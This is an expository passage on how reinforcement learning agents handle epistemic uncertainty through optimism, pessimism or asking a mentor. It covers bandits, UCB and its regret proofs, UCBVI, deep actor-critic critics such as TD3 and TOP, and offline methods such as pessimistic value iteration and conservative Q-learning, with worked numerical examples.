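# Optimism, pessimism and asking an expert under uncertainty in reinforcement learning

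## Uncertainty a learner can reduce, and three ways to respond to it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, advertising and medical treatment, and AI developers use it to refine large language models. Each decision the agent makes can change the situation it faces next. At the start, the agent does not know what its actions will do. It can try unfamiliar actions because they might turn out well, which researchers call optimism. It can also keep to actions for which it already has good evidence, which they call pessimism, or ask someone who knows.

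### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts. A state describes the current situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. An action is something the agent can do there, such as turning left or prescribing a drug. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward is a number, here between 0 and 1, that the agent receives for acting. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now has a present value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The name "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and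 action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The value of a policy from a given state is the average, over all chance outcomes, of the total discounted reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … that the agent receives if it starts there and follows the policy. At least one policy has the highest possible value from every state. An agent that knew the transition rule and the rewards could compute such a policy without any experience, but the agent doesn't know them, so it has to learn.

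Much of the theory starts from a simpler case, the bandit, which is a decision process with a single state. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, or arms, each with its own average payout. In every round the gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays, but not what the other arms would have paid. Because there is only one state, a pull has no effect on later rounds, and the gambler has only the average payouts to learn. The bandit therefore leaves out one serious danger, traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover lost reward.

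### Ignorance and chance

An agent can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, which remains however much data the agent collects. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias. After thousands of flips, the agent knows the bias almost exactly, but the next flip is still as random as the first. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that a program playing an unfamiliar arcade game faces both kinds of uncertainty. It can learn the rules by playing, but if the game is Tetris, it cannot know the shape of the next piece however long it plays.

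In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities express the randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of what those probabilities are. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes the learner's situation as epistemic uncertainty about aleatoric uncertainty. A richer description of the problem can turn one kind into the other. For example, a patient's reaction to a drug may look like pure chance to a doctor who knows only the patient's age, but become largely predictable once the doctor has a blood test. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, therefore warns against treating the distinction as absolute, since it holds only for a fixed description of the problem.

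Only epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce, gives the agent a reason to experiment. If the agent already knows an arm's average payout well, it learns nothing more by pulling that arm, even if individual payouts vary widely. But an arm that has never been pulled might be the best one, even if its payouts are steady.

### Learning by acting and learning from a record

The source of the data matters as much as the amount. In online learning, the agent collects its own data by acting, so it can investigate whatever it is unsure about, but it must balance exploration (trying things to learn about them) against exploitation (using what it already knows). In offline learning, the agent must produce a policy from a fixed dataset without further trials.

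Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why anyone would settle for learning from recorded data alone. In a simulator, a foolish action wastes a little computing time. But when the environment consists of patients, students or customers, there is often no accurate simulator, and an online learner would have to make its early mistakes on real people. Records of ordinary practice already exist or are easy to gather without changing how anyone makes decisions.

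The policy that collected such records is called the behavior policy or logging policy, and it might be the habits of the doctors in one hospital. Coverage is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that some other policy would visit. If the doctors almost never prescribed a certain drug, the dataset has poor coverage of any policy that relies on that drug, even if it contains a million records. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) contrasts an online agent, which creates its own coverage by exploring, with an offline agent, which has only the coverage the behavior policy provided.

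When coverage is poor, more data of the same sort may not reduce epistemic uncertainty, even though it is usually defined as the reducible kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two conditions, 0 and 1, and one hidden coin toss. Under condition 0, each outcome is a new coin flip, independent of the hidden toss. Under condition 1, the outcome equals the hidden toss. The learner has to predict the outcome under condition 1, but all its data come from condition 0. After a million records, its odds are still fifty-fifty, although a single observation under condition 1 would give it the answer. The learner is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, yet more data from condition 0 will never help. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the source of the new data as well as on the uncertainty itself. A log in which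 nobody prescribed the drug has the same defect. An agent can get the missing information by trying the drug or asking someone who has tried it, or it can use pessimism to decide without that information.

Researchers usually judge online learners by cumulative regret and offline learners by suboptimality. Cumulative regret is the reward lost over the whole learning period compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. In a bandit, it is the sum over rounds of the difference between the best arm's average payout and that of the arm the agent pulled. Every poor choice adds to it, including those made only to learn. Suboptimality, or simple regret, is the gap in value between the best policy and the one the learner finally returns, so it excludes losses during learning. Steier argues that where mistakes have serious consequences, as in clinical trials, a low average loss is not enough,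 and practitioners need a guarantee, at a stated level of confidence, about the policy they will deploy.

A new policy can sensibly be compared with current practice as well as with the best policy. A hospital or a company often wants to know first whether the new policy will do worse than the current one. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) therefore measures regret against both the best arm and the logging policy.

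### Confidence intervals

To respond to epistemic uncertainty, an agent needs to measure it, commonly with a confidence interval, which is a range around an estimate that contains the true value with at least a stated probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on either side of the average of n independent observations, where δ is the largest acceptable probability of error. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many observations.

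With δ at about 0.27, the formula reduces to 1/√n, which is convenient for mental arithmetic and gives at least 73 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence, the interval must be about 1.36 times as wide. Working algorithms use even wider intervals because the intervals for all the arms must hold at the same time and, in the online setting, in every round.

### Three arms

Suppose an agent has a record of 129 pulls on three arms, with rewards between 0 and 1, and uses 1/√n as its width.

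| Arm | Trials | Average reward | Width | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| C | 25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An agent that chooses by plain average picks B. B's lead over A is 0.05, based on four trials, and B's interval contains all of A's, so the record does not show which is better. In general, averages over few trials vary a lot, so the arm with the highest average is often one that has just been lucky.

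Optimism means choosing the option with the highest plausible value, which is its estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. The simplest optimistic algorithm, the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), chooses the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. Here that is again B, at 1.15. (No average reward can exceed 1, but B still comes first if its upper end is capped there.) The plain average also favors B, but this is a coincidence. If B had averaged 0.45, the plain average would have favored A, while UCB would still have chosen B, whose upper end would be 0.95. Without B, UCB would choose C, despite its having the lowest average, because with 25 trials its interval is wide enough to reach 0.75.

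Pessimism means choosing by the lowest plausible value, which is the estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty. The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule does this by taking the arm whose interval has the highest lower end, here A at 0.50. The agent gives up the chance that B is excellent in return for an arm that is unlikely to give much less reward than estimated.

The risk of each choice depends on B's true average. Let A's true average be 0.60, and suppose first that B's is only 0.40. Each pull of B then loses the optimist 0.20 in expected reward compared with pulling A, but it also narrows B's interval. If each new pull returned exactly 0.40, B's upper end would drop below C's 0.75 after ten more pulls, and the agent would switch to another arm after a total loss of 2.0. With only one round left, the pull loses the same 0.20 and the agent has no chance to use what it learns. Sentenac and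 colleagues give this case, a single unexplored arm and a very short horizon, as an example of UCB exploring too much. An offline learner can lose much more. If its final policy is "always pull B", it gets no later evidence to correct the mistake, and using the policy for a thousand rounds loses 200 in expected reward.

Now suppose that B's true average is 0.80. The optimist soon finds this out. The pessimist keeps pulling A and loses an average of 0.20 per round, so the loss over a thousand rounds is again 200. More rounds do not help. As long as A keeps averaging 0.60, its lower end rises toward 0.60, while B's stays at 0.15 because LCB never tries B a fifth time. The pessimist can at least count on doing about as well as the behavior policy, whose pulls averaged 0.59 in the record.

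### Asking

The querying agent instead asks which arm is best and pulls that arm. It asks a mentor, an expert, human or machine, who can show or take an action on request. In Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent may hand over control at any step, and the mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe, picks the action. Cohen and Hutter added the mentor because their agent is pessimistic, and pessimism alone discourages it from trying anything new. The word "expert" can overstate the mentor's ability. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) deliberately avoids it because the paper's results hold even for a mentor who is far from the best possible.

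Asking an expert takes money, computing power or time. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, give the example of an online platform that has to decide whether each new post is harmful. Human reviewers judge better than the algorithm, but the platform can send them only a small share of the posts. Bacchiocchi and colleagues model this limit as a budget, a fixed number of rounds in which the learner may ask. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead adds a penalty to the regret for every query, so that a unit of penalty counts the same as a unit of reward lost on a bad arm. A query in this model reveals the reward of the arm the agent has just pulled, whereas a query in Bacchiocchi and colleagues' model reveals which arm will give the highest reward in the current round. Because rewards are random, that arm may not be the one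 with the highest average reward.

Suppose the mentor does know the averages, and B's is 0.80. One truthful answer then moves a pessimist from A to B and gains it 0.20 in every remaining round. The answer is worth 2.0 with ten rounds to go but only 0.20 with one, so the same penalty for asking can be justified early and not late. If B's average is 0.40, the mentor says "A", which the pessimist would have chosen anyway, so it takes the penalty and gains nothing. The agent has to decide whether to ask before it knows which of these answers it will get. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) explains that high uncertainty alone does not justify asking, because in a very noisy state the same action may be best under every plausible model of the world, and then no answer can improve the decision. Similarly, an entirely new state may have one obviously good action, while asking can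 still be worthwhile in a familiar state where the best action is unclear.

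## How optimism drives exploration in online learning

An online learner that always takes the arm with the best average so far can settle permanently on a bad arm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example with two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so arm 2's true average is 0.75. The learner tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, arm 2 gives 0 on its first trial. Its recorded average is then 0, so the learner never tries it again and loses 0.25 in expected reward on every later round.

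A simple remedy is to pick an arm at random in a small share of the rounds. This ensures that arm 2 keeps being tried, but it also keeps sampling arms that the data have already shown to be poor. If the share is chosen optimally, the upper bound on regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with roughly √T for UCB. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are 10,000 for random exploration and 1,000 for UCB.

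### UCB and its regret

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced the standard version of the algorithm, UCB1. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, presents it in a slightly simpler form, for K arms and a known number of rounds T:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. For each arm, compute the average reward so far and the width r = √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm.
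3. Pull the arm with the highest sum of average and width.
4. Update that arm's average and count, and go back to step 2.

Auer and colleagues use the current round t in place of T, so the number of rounds need not be known in advance. For 10,000 rounds the width is about 4.3/√n, over four times the width in the three-arm example. Slivkins shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², all the intervals then contain their arms' true means in every round. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a fixed number of observations, but under UCB the number of times an arm is pulled depends on its earlier rewards. Slivkins therefore imagines each arm's rewards written on a tape before the start. The inequality then covers the first entry, the first two and so on, so the argument works however many entries the learner reads.

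Now suppose that all the intervals do hold. Call the best arm a*, with true average μ*, and the arm that UCB pulls a, with true average μ(a) and width r(a). The upper end of a*'s interval is at least μ*, because the interval contains μ*. The upper end for a is at least as high, or UCB would not have pulled a. That upper end is a's recorded average plus r(a), and the recorded average exceeds μ(a) by at most r(a). Written as one line:

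μ* ≤ upper end of a* ≤ upper end of a ≤ μ(a) + 2r(a)

So the regret of a round, μ* − μ(a), is at most 2r(a), twice the width of the chosen arm. This bound doesn't depend on the width of the best arm, so the learner can do well while still knowing little about that arm.

Summing the widths gives a bound on the total regret. Successive pulls of one arm have widths c/√1, c/√2, c/√3 and so on, with c = √(2 ln T), and the first n of these sum to at most 2c√n. An arm pulled n times therefore contributes at most 4c√n to the regret. The K pull counts add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when each count is T/K, so that sum is at most √(KT). Total regret is then at most 4√(2KT ln T), plus at most K for the opening pulls, which is of order √(KT) up to a logarithmic factor.

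For three arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 2,970, or 0.30 per round, which is weak when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a million rounds, it is about 36,400, or 0.036 per round. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, since Slivkins also proves that every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some bandit.

Easier bandits allow a stronger guarantee. If an arm is worse than the best by a gap Δ, UCB can pull it only while 2r ≥ Δ, or equivalently while n ≤ 8 ln T/Δ². With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 1,840 pulls, for a loss of about 370. Running a hundred times as long, for a million rounds, raises the limit by only half, to about 2,760 pulls.

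The learner in the two-arm example underestimated an arm and so never got the data to correct its mistake. UCB overestimates arms instead. It chooses a much worse arm only if that arm's confidence interval is wide, and each pull narrows the interval, so it can't repeat the mistake for long. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) traces the regret proofs of most optimistic bandit algorithms to this one property, that the interval narrows with repeated pulls.

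### Optimism over many steps

In a Markov decision process, an action that yields no immediate reward may still be worth taking for the states it leads to, so the learner has to be optimistic about whole courses of action. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) does this with an algorithm called UCRL2, which keeps confidence regions around the estimated rewards and transition probabilities. UCRL2 finds the decision process within these regions that would allow the highest reward, then follows that process's best policy until it has enough new data to plan again.

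With S states, A actions and T steps, UCRL2 has regret of order DS√(AT), up to logarithms. D is the diameter, which means that for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other within D steps on average. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(DSAT).

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, put the bonus directly into the calculation of values. Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), learns in episodes of H steps, each followed by a restart. It builds on value iteration, a standard way of computing the best policy when the transition rule is known. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, note that such planning methods often serve as the foundation for algorithms that have to learn the rule. Before each episode,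 UCBVI computes an optimistic value Q for taking action x in state s at step h:

Q_h(s, x) = R(s, x) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, x) V_{h+1}(s′) + b(s, x)

Here R is the immediate reward, P̂ is the share of past trials in which the action led to state s′, and V_{h+1}(s′) is the highest Q available there at the next step. The sum of the reward and the average next value is called a Bellman backup. The bonus b, in the simpler of two versions, is 7HL/√N, where N counts the trials of that action in that state and L is a logarithmic factor. The algorithm limits every value to H, the maximum total reward in an episode, and gives that maximum to any action it has never tried. It works backward from the last step, so each V_{h+1} includes the bonuses of later steps.

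In a small example, the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action. At the start of an episode the agent can open a door, which gives a reward of 0.60 and ends the episode, or walk down a corridor, which gives no reward and leads to a room with two levers. It has tried the door and the corridor 100 times each. In the room it has pulled the old lever 96 times, for an average of 0.20, and the new lever 4 times, for an average of 0.30. The new lever's optimistic value is 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. The corridor's is 0 + 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90, which is higher than the door's 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, so the agent takes the familiar corridor because it is still uncertain about the new lever. If the new lever continues to average 0.30, seven more trips bring the corridor's value just below 0.70, and the agent returns to the door. Those trips earn 2.1 less reward in total than opening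 the door seven times would have.

UCBVI also has a better guarantee than UCRL2 in problems with many states. UCRL2 has to bound the error in S transition probabilities for each action, whereas UCBVI has to bound only the error in the expected value of the next state. For long enough runs, this replaces a factor of S in the regret with √S. A second version of the bonus uses the observed variance of the next state's value, so it explores less where all the likely next states are about equally good. Its regret is of order √(HSAT), which matches the best possible up to logarithms, but Azar and colleagues prove this only when T is at least H³S³A. With 10 steps per episode, 100 states and 4 actions, that is four billion steps. Steier reports that later work settled the tabular case, in which the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, by showing that finding a policy within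 ε of the best takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes.

These guarantees assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In UCBVI, the restart after each episode ensures this, since a bad decision can reduce reward only for the rest of that episode. For UCRL2, *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) states the condition as a "communicating" process, in which the agent can get from every state to every other. If the process has a trap that the agent cannot leave, the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, because the agent gets the data that would correct its mistake only after entering the trap.

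### Actions worth taking only for their information

UCB takes an action only while that action might be the best one. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, show how expensive this can be when one arm carries information about the others. In their setting, a linear bandit, every arm is a known pair of numbers, and its average reward is the first number times one unknown coefficient plus the second number times another. The true coefficients are 1 and 0. With one choice of their constants, the three arms are these:

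| Arm | Pair | True average |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Third | (0.9999, 0.0016) | 0.9999 |

The third arm would be better than the first if the second coefficient were above 1/16, so the learner has to rule that out. Pulling the second arm measures this coefficient directly but adds 1 to the regret each time. Pulling the third arm adds almost no regret, but it multiplies the coefficient by 0.0016, which makes it hard to detect in the noise. Over a long run of n rounds, the plan with the least regret pulls the second arm about 512 ln n times. An optimistic learner stops pulling it after about 8 ln n pulls, when the upper end of the arm's confidence interval falls below 1 and it can no longer be the best arm. The learner must then get the rest of its information from the third arm, which brings its regret to almost 20,000 ln n. The ratio of this regret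 to the least possible grows without limit as the third arm moves closer to the first.

The result concerns the constant in front of ln n in very long runs. Optimism is still close to the best possible in the worst case, as Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge. Their alternative algorithm estimates the gaps, computes the set of pulls that would confirm them with the least regret, and switches to UCB if the estimates turn out wrong. They call it "extraordinarily naive" and prove nothing useful about it for short runs.

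Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is the main alternative to optimism. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the models that could explain its data, draws one at random, and acts as if it were true. For K arms over T rounds, its regret averaged over the prior distribution is at most √(KT ln K). In a Markov decision process, the learner draws a whole process at the start of each episode. But posterior sampling fails in the same three-arm example as optimism, because once the second arm looks clearly worse, it is almost never the best arm in the model drawn.

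Information-directed sampling can deliberately pull a losing arm because it weighs each action's expected loss against the information the action should bring. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations on a version of the example. The paper's algorithms, whose index resembles that trade-off, had much lower regret than the standard optimistic and posterior-sampling methods, and one did about as well as information-directed sampling.

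### Why deep online learners use pessimistic critics

UCRL2 and UCBVI count visits to each state, which is impractical when a state is a camera image or the exact position of every joint in a robot. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead. In an actor-critic method, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their value. The critic learns by Bellman backups from its own estimates of later states.

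Such estimates tend to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0 and the critic's error on each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is +1 three times in four, so the learner overestimates the value of its best action by 0.5 on average. The backup then passes this error to earlier states. In UCB, an overestimate reflects a lack of data and shrinks with each trial. A network's overestimate need not reflect a lack of data or shrink with each trial, because every update also changes the network's estimates for other states. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the limited success of optimistic methods with deep networks to this problem.

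TD3, an algorithm from 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in every backup. This rough form of pessimism became common in the control of simulated robots. It stabilizes learning, but it can also lead the agent to avoid actions that would have brought more reward in the long run. Optimistic Actor-Critic (2019) therefore trained its critics on a lower bound and chose its exploratory actions by an upper bound.

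Moskovitz and colleagues let the agent choose between optimism and pessimism as it learns. Their method, TOP, has two critics that each predict a distribution of returns. TOP averages the two predictions and adds β times a measure of their disagreement, which represents epistemic uncertainty. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm sets β to −1 or 0, and its reward is the improvement over the previous episode's score. Moskovitz and colleagues call β = 0 optimistic, even though it adds no bonus, because the plain average already tends to be too high. A fixed β of 0 beat a fixed β of −1 on HalfCheetah, a running task, but did worse on Hopper, a one-legged robot. TOP roughly matched the better setting on each.

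They then trained every method for one million steps on seven simulated tasks, with ten runs each. The middle column shows results for TD3 with TOP's distributional critics but without the switching.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with distributional critics | TOP with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,899 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,560 | 5,111 |
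| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,336 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 8,582 | 9,299 | 9,337 |
| Reacher | −4.22 | −3.95 | −3.85 |

On Ant, two-thirds of the gain over TD3 came with the distributional critics alone, but on Hopper nearly all of it came with the switching. During training, the agent became more optimistic on Humanoid, while on Ant it grew more pessimistic until about halfway and then less so. Results from camera images were more mixed. TOP had the highest or joint highest score on five of six tasks after 500,000 steps, but led on only one after 100,000.

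Later methods combined optimism and pessimism. *DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) trains a set of critics spaced evenly from pessimistic to optimistic and improves the policy using the median of their errors. In DROP, an optimistic critic gives more weight to outcomes that were better than it predicted, and a pessimistic critic gives more weight to those that were worse. The critics do not estimate their own uncertainty. This saves computation, but it means that DROP's optimism, unlike UCB's, does not single out unfamiliar actions. In Kobayashi's tests, DROP learned all the benchmark tasks and performed comparably to the leading algorithms.

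## How pessimism protects offline learning from misleading data

An arm with few trials can have the highest average reward just by luck, and an offline learner that picks it gets no later trials to correct the mistake.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate how data can mislead with a bandit in which every arm's true average is 0, rewards have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and one arm appears in the data only once. Suppose there are ten arms and the other nine have 100 observations each. Their recorded averages are typically off by about 0.1, while the tenth arm's single reward is typically off by about 1. The tenth arm has the highest recorded average in about 44 percent of datasets, and its reward in those datasets averages about 0.9. Across all datasets, the highest recorded average is, on average, 0.48 above that arm's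 true average.

This doesn't reduce expected reward when all the arms are equally good. But if the tenth arm's true average is −0.5, the learner still picks it in about 26 percent of datasets, and then loses 0.5 in expected reward each time it acts. If the learner first subtracts 2/√n from each arm's average, where n is the number of observations of that arm, it picks the bad arm in fewer than 1 percent of datasets.

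Jin and colleagues call the problem spurious correlation. The same data determine both which arm is chosen and how wrong its estimate is, so the choice and the error are linked even though neither is related to the arm's true value.

### Three sources of suboptimality

The same problem arises in a decision process with H steps. At step h, the learner estimates the value Q̂_h(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Jin and colleagues compare Q̂_h(s, a) with the true Bellman backup, which combines the real rewards and transition probabilities with the learner's value estimates for the next state. The error ι_h(s, a) is the true backup minus Q̂_h(s, a), so it is positive when the learner underestimates the backup and negative when it overestimates it.

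Let π̂ be the learned policy and π* the best one. Jin and colleagues prove that the suboptimality of π̂ is exactly the sum of three terms:

1. Spurious correlation, −E_π̂[Σ ι_h]: the total overestimate along the path that the learned policy follows, on average.
2. Intrinsic uncertainty, E_π*[Σ ι_h]: the total underestimate along the best policy's path.
3. Optimization error, E_π*[Σ (Q̂_h(s, π*) − Q̂_h(s, π̂))]: the amount by which the learner's own estimates favor the best policy's actions over the ones it chose.

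In the bandit where all true averages are 0, the first term averages 0.48, the second 0 and the third −0.48. They add up to 0 because no arm is better than another. The third term can never be positive if the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. The second term involves only the best policy, which doesn't depend on the data, so unbiased errors in a bandit average out. Errors in the first term don't average out, because the learner tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated.

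### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues remove the first term with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). It needs an uncertainty quantifier Γ_h(s, a), a number large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, every estimated backup lies within Γ of the true one. The algorithm sets the value after the last step to 0 and works backward from step H to step 1:

1. Estimate the Bellman backup of every action from the data.
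2. Subtract Γ_h(s, a).
3. Raise any negative result to 0, and cap any result at H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can bring.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result.
5. Use that result as the value of the state, and go back one step.

This is the same calculation as in UCBVI, except that the bonus is subtracted as a penalty. In the earlier example of the door and the corridor to the two levers, suppose that the new lever has averaged 0.80 over its four pulls instead of 0.30. The trial counts are unchanged and the penalty is 1/√n. A planner that uses the averages alone values the corridor at 0.80 and takes it. PEVI values the new lever at 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, the corridor at 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and the door at 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so it opens the door.

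### Why only the best policy's path matters

The main guarantee for PEVI is that, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

suboptimality ≤ 2 E_π*[Σ Γ_h(s_h, a_h)].

The right-hand side is twice the total uncertainty that the best policy would meet on its way through the process.

To prove it, suppose that every estimated backup lies within Γ of the true one. Subtracting Γ then gives a value no higher than the true backup. Raising negative values to 0 does not change this, because rewards are never negative and so the true backup isn't either. PEVI therefore never overestimates a backup, so ι is at least 0 everywhere. The estimated backup is also at least the true one minus Γ, so the value after the penalty is at least the true backup minus 2Γ. The cap never lowers this value, because it is no higher than the true backup, which is within the cap. Hence ι lies between 0 and 2Γ for every state, action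 and step.

Spurious correlation is at most 0 because ι is never negative, and optimization error is at most 0 because PEVI takes the action with the highest value. That leaves intrinsic uncertainty, which is at most the sum of 2Γ along the best policy's path.

The data can be very thin off the best path without weakening PEVI's guarantee. Only an overestimate could draw the learner away from that path, and PEVI makes none. Underestimating an action off the path only makes PEVI less likely to take it. By contrast, Jiang and Xie show that the guarantee for a learner that uses plain averages depends on its worst estimate for any arm.

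The proof also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. In the example, the door's path has a total penalty of 0.10, so if the penalties cover the errors, PEVI's policy earns at least 0.60 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.40. The new lever's path has a total penalty of 0.60, so the bound on PEVI's loss relative to the lever is 1.20. This is more than the lever's entire reward, so it guarantees nothing. If the lever really averages 0.80, PEVI gives up 0.20 in every episode.

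Theorists call this requirement single-policy coverage because the dataset only has to cover one good policy. Earlier guarantees needed all-policy coverage, meaning enough data about every policy the learner might return. Jiang and Xie show how demanding this is with a tree-shaped process, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 paths, so a dataset needs over a million episodes to contain each path once. Under single-policy coverage, a few hundred records of one good path can be enough for the learner to do about as well as that path.

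PEVI's guarantee assumes that each recorded reward and next state depend only on the recorded state and action. If this assumption holds, whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even adversarially. Medical records can violate the assumption. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look strong, and the records leave out how patients look, the drug will appear better than it is. A penalty for small samples does not correct this error, which stays the same size however many records there are.

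### The linear case and its limits

To use PEVI, a designer has to find a valid Γ. Jin and colleagues do this for linear decision processes, in which a known list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s, a), describes each state and action, and the average rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. PEVI can then estimate each backup by ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the coefficients small, with the penalty

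Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ).

The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the data plus the identity matrix, so it measures how well the data cover each direction of feature space. The penalty is large when φ(s, a) points in a direction that the data rarely cover. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the action appears in that state at that step. With richer features, the learner can be confident about an action it has never seen if similar actions are common in the data.

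The multiplier β is of order dH, up to a logarithmic factor. If the dataset contains K trajectories and its coverage of the best policy's features grows in proportion to K, the suboptimality is at most of order d^(3/2) H²/√K, up to a logarithmic factor. Quadrupling the number of trajectories therefore halves the bound, ignoring that factor.

No algorithm can remove the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues consider a process in which the first action leads to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or a bad state, which gives none. The agent then stays in that state until the end. Two actions have different chances of reaching the good state, and the learner has to tell from the data which is better. For any algorithm, some version of this problem makes the expected suboptimality at least a constant times the sum of √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) along the best path. PEVI's upper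 bound has the same form but is larger by a factor of β, so the two bounds depend on the data in the same way but differ in their dependence on d and H. PEVI is therefore nearly optimal in the worst case, though other rules may be too.

### Large state spaces

Outside the linear case, a separate error bar for every state and action is hard to obtain. People often treat the last layer of a neural network as the feature vector φ instead, but Jiang and Xie point out that the guarantee then no longer holds.

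They describe an alternative that needs no such error bars. For each candidate policy, the learner keeps every value function that fits the data about as well as the true one should. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, then returns the policy with the highest score. If the data say little about a policy, very different value functions fit them, and the lowest is likely to be poor. With n recorded transitions, the loss compared with any chosen policy is at most of order

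V_max/(1 − γ) × √(C ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n),

where V_max is the largest possible total reward, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C, the concentrability coefficient, measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state and action and how often they appear in the data. If a policy spends 10 percent of its time in a situation that makes up 1 percent of the data, C is at least 10, and the learner needs at least ten times as much data as it would with perfect coverage. If the policy relies on something absent from the data, C is infinite, and Steier notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

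The learner doesn't need to know C, which would require knowing where each policy leads. But searching all policies and value functions is impractical. The PSPI algorithm finds the lowest plausible value function for its current policy, raises the probability of actions with high values under that function, and repeats. It then returns a random mixture of the policies it has produced. PSPI is efficient with linear functions, but with neural networks the search for the lowest plausible function is a minimax problem that is difficult to tune.

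### What CQL, MOPO and MOReL penalize

Three methods from 2020 brought pessimism to neural networks in simpler ways. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the values of actions that the learned policy favors but the data rarely contain. An ordinary critic learns only from recorded actions, yet its backups use the values of actions that the new policy would choose. If one of those values is too high, the policy moves toward that action. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore adds a term to the critic's training loss:

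α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions)

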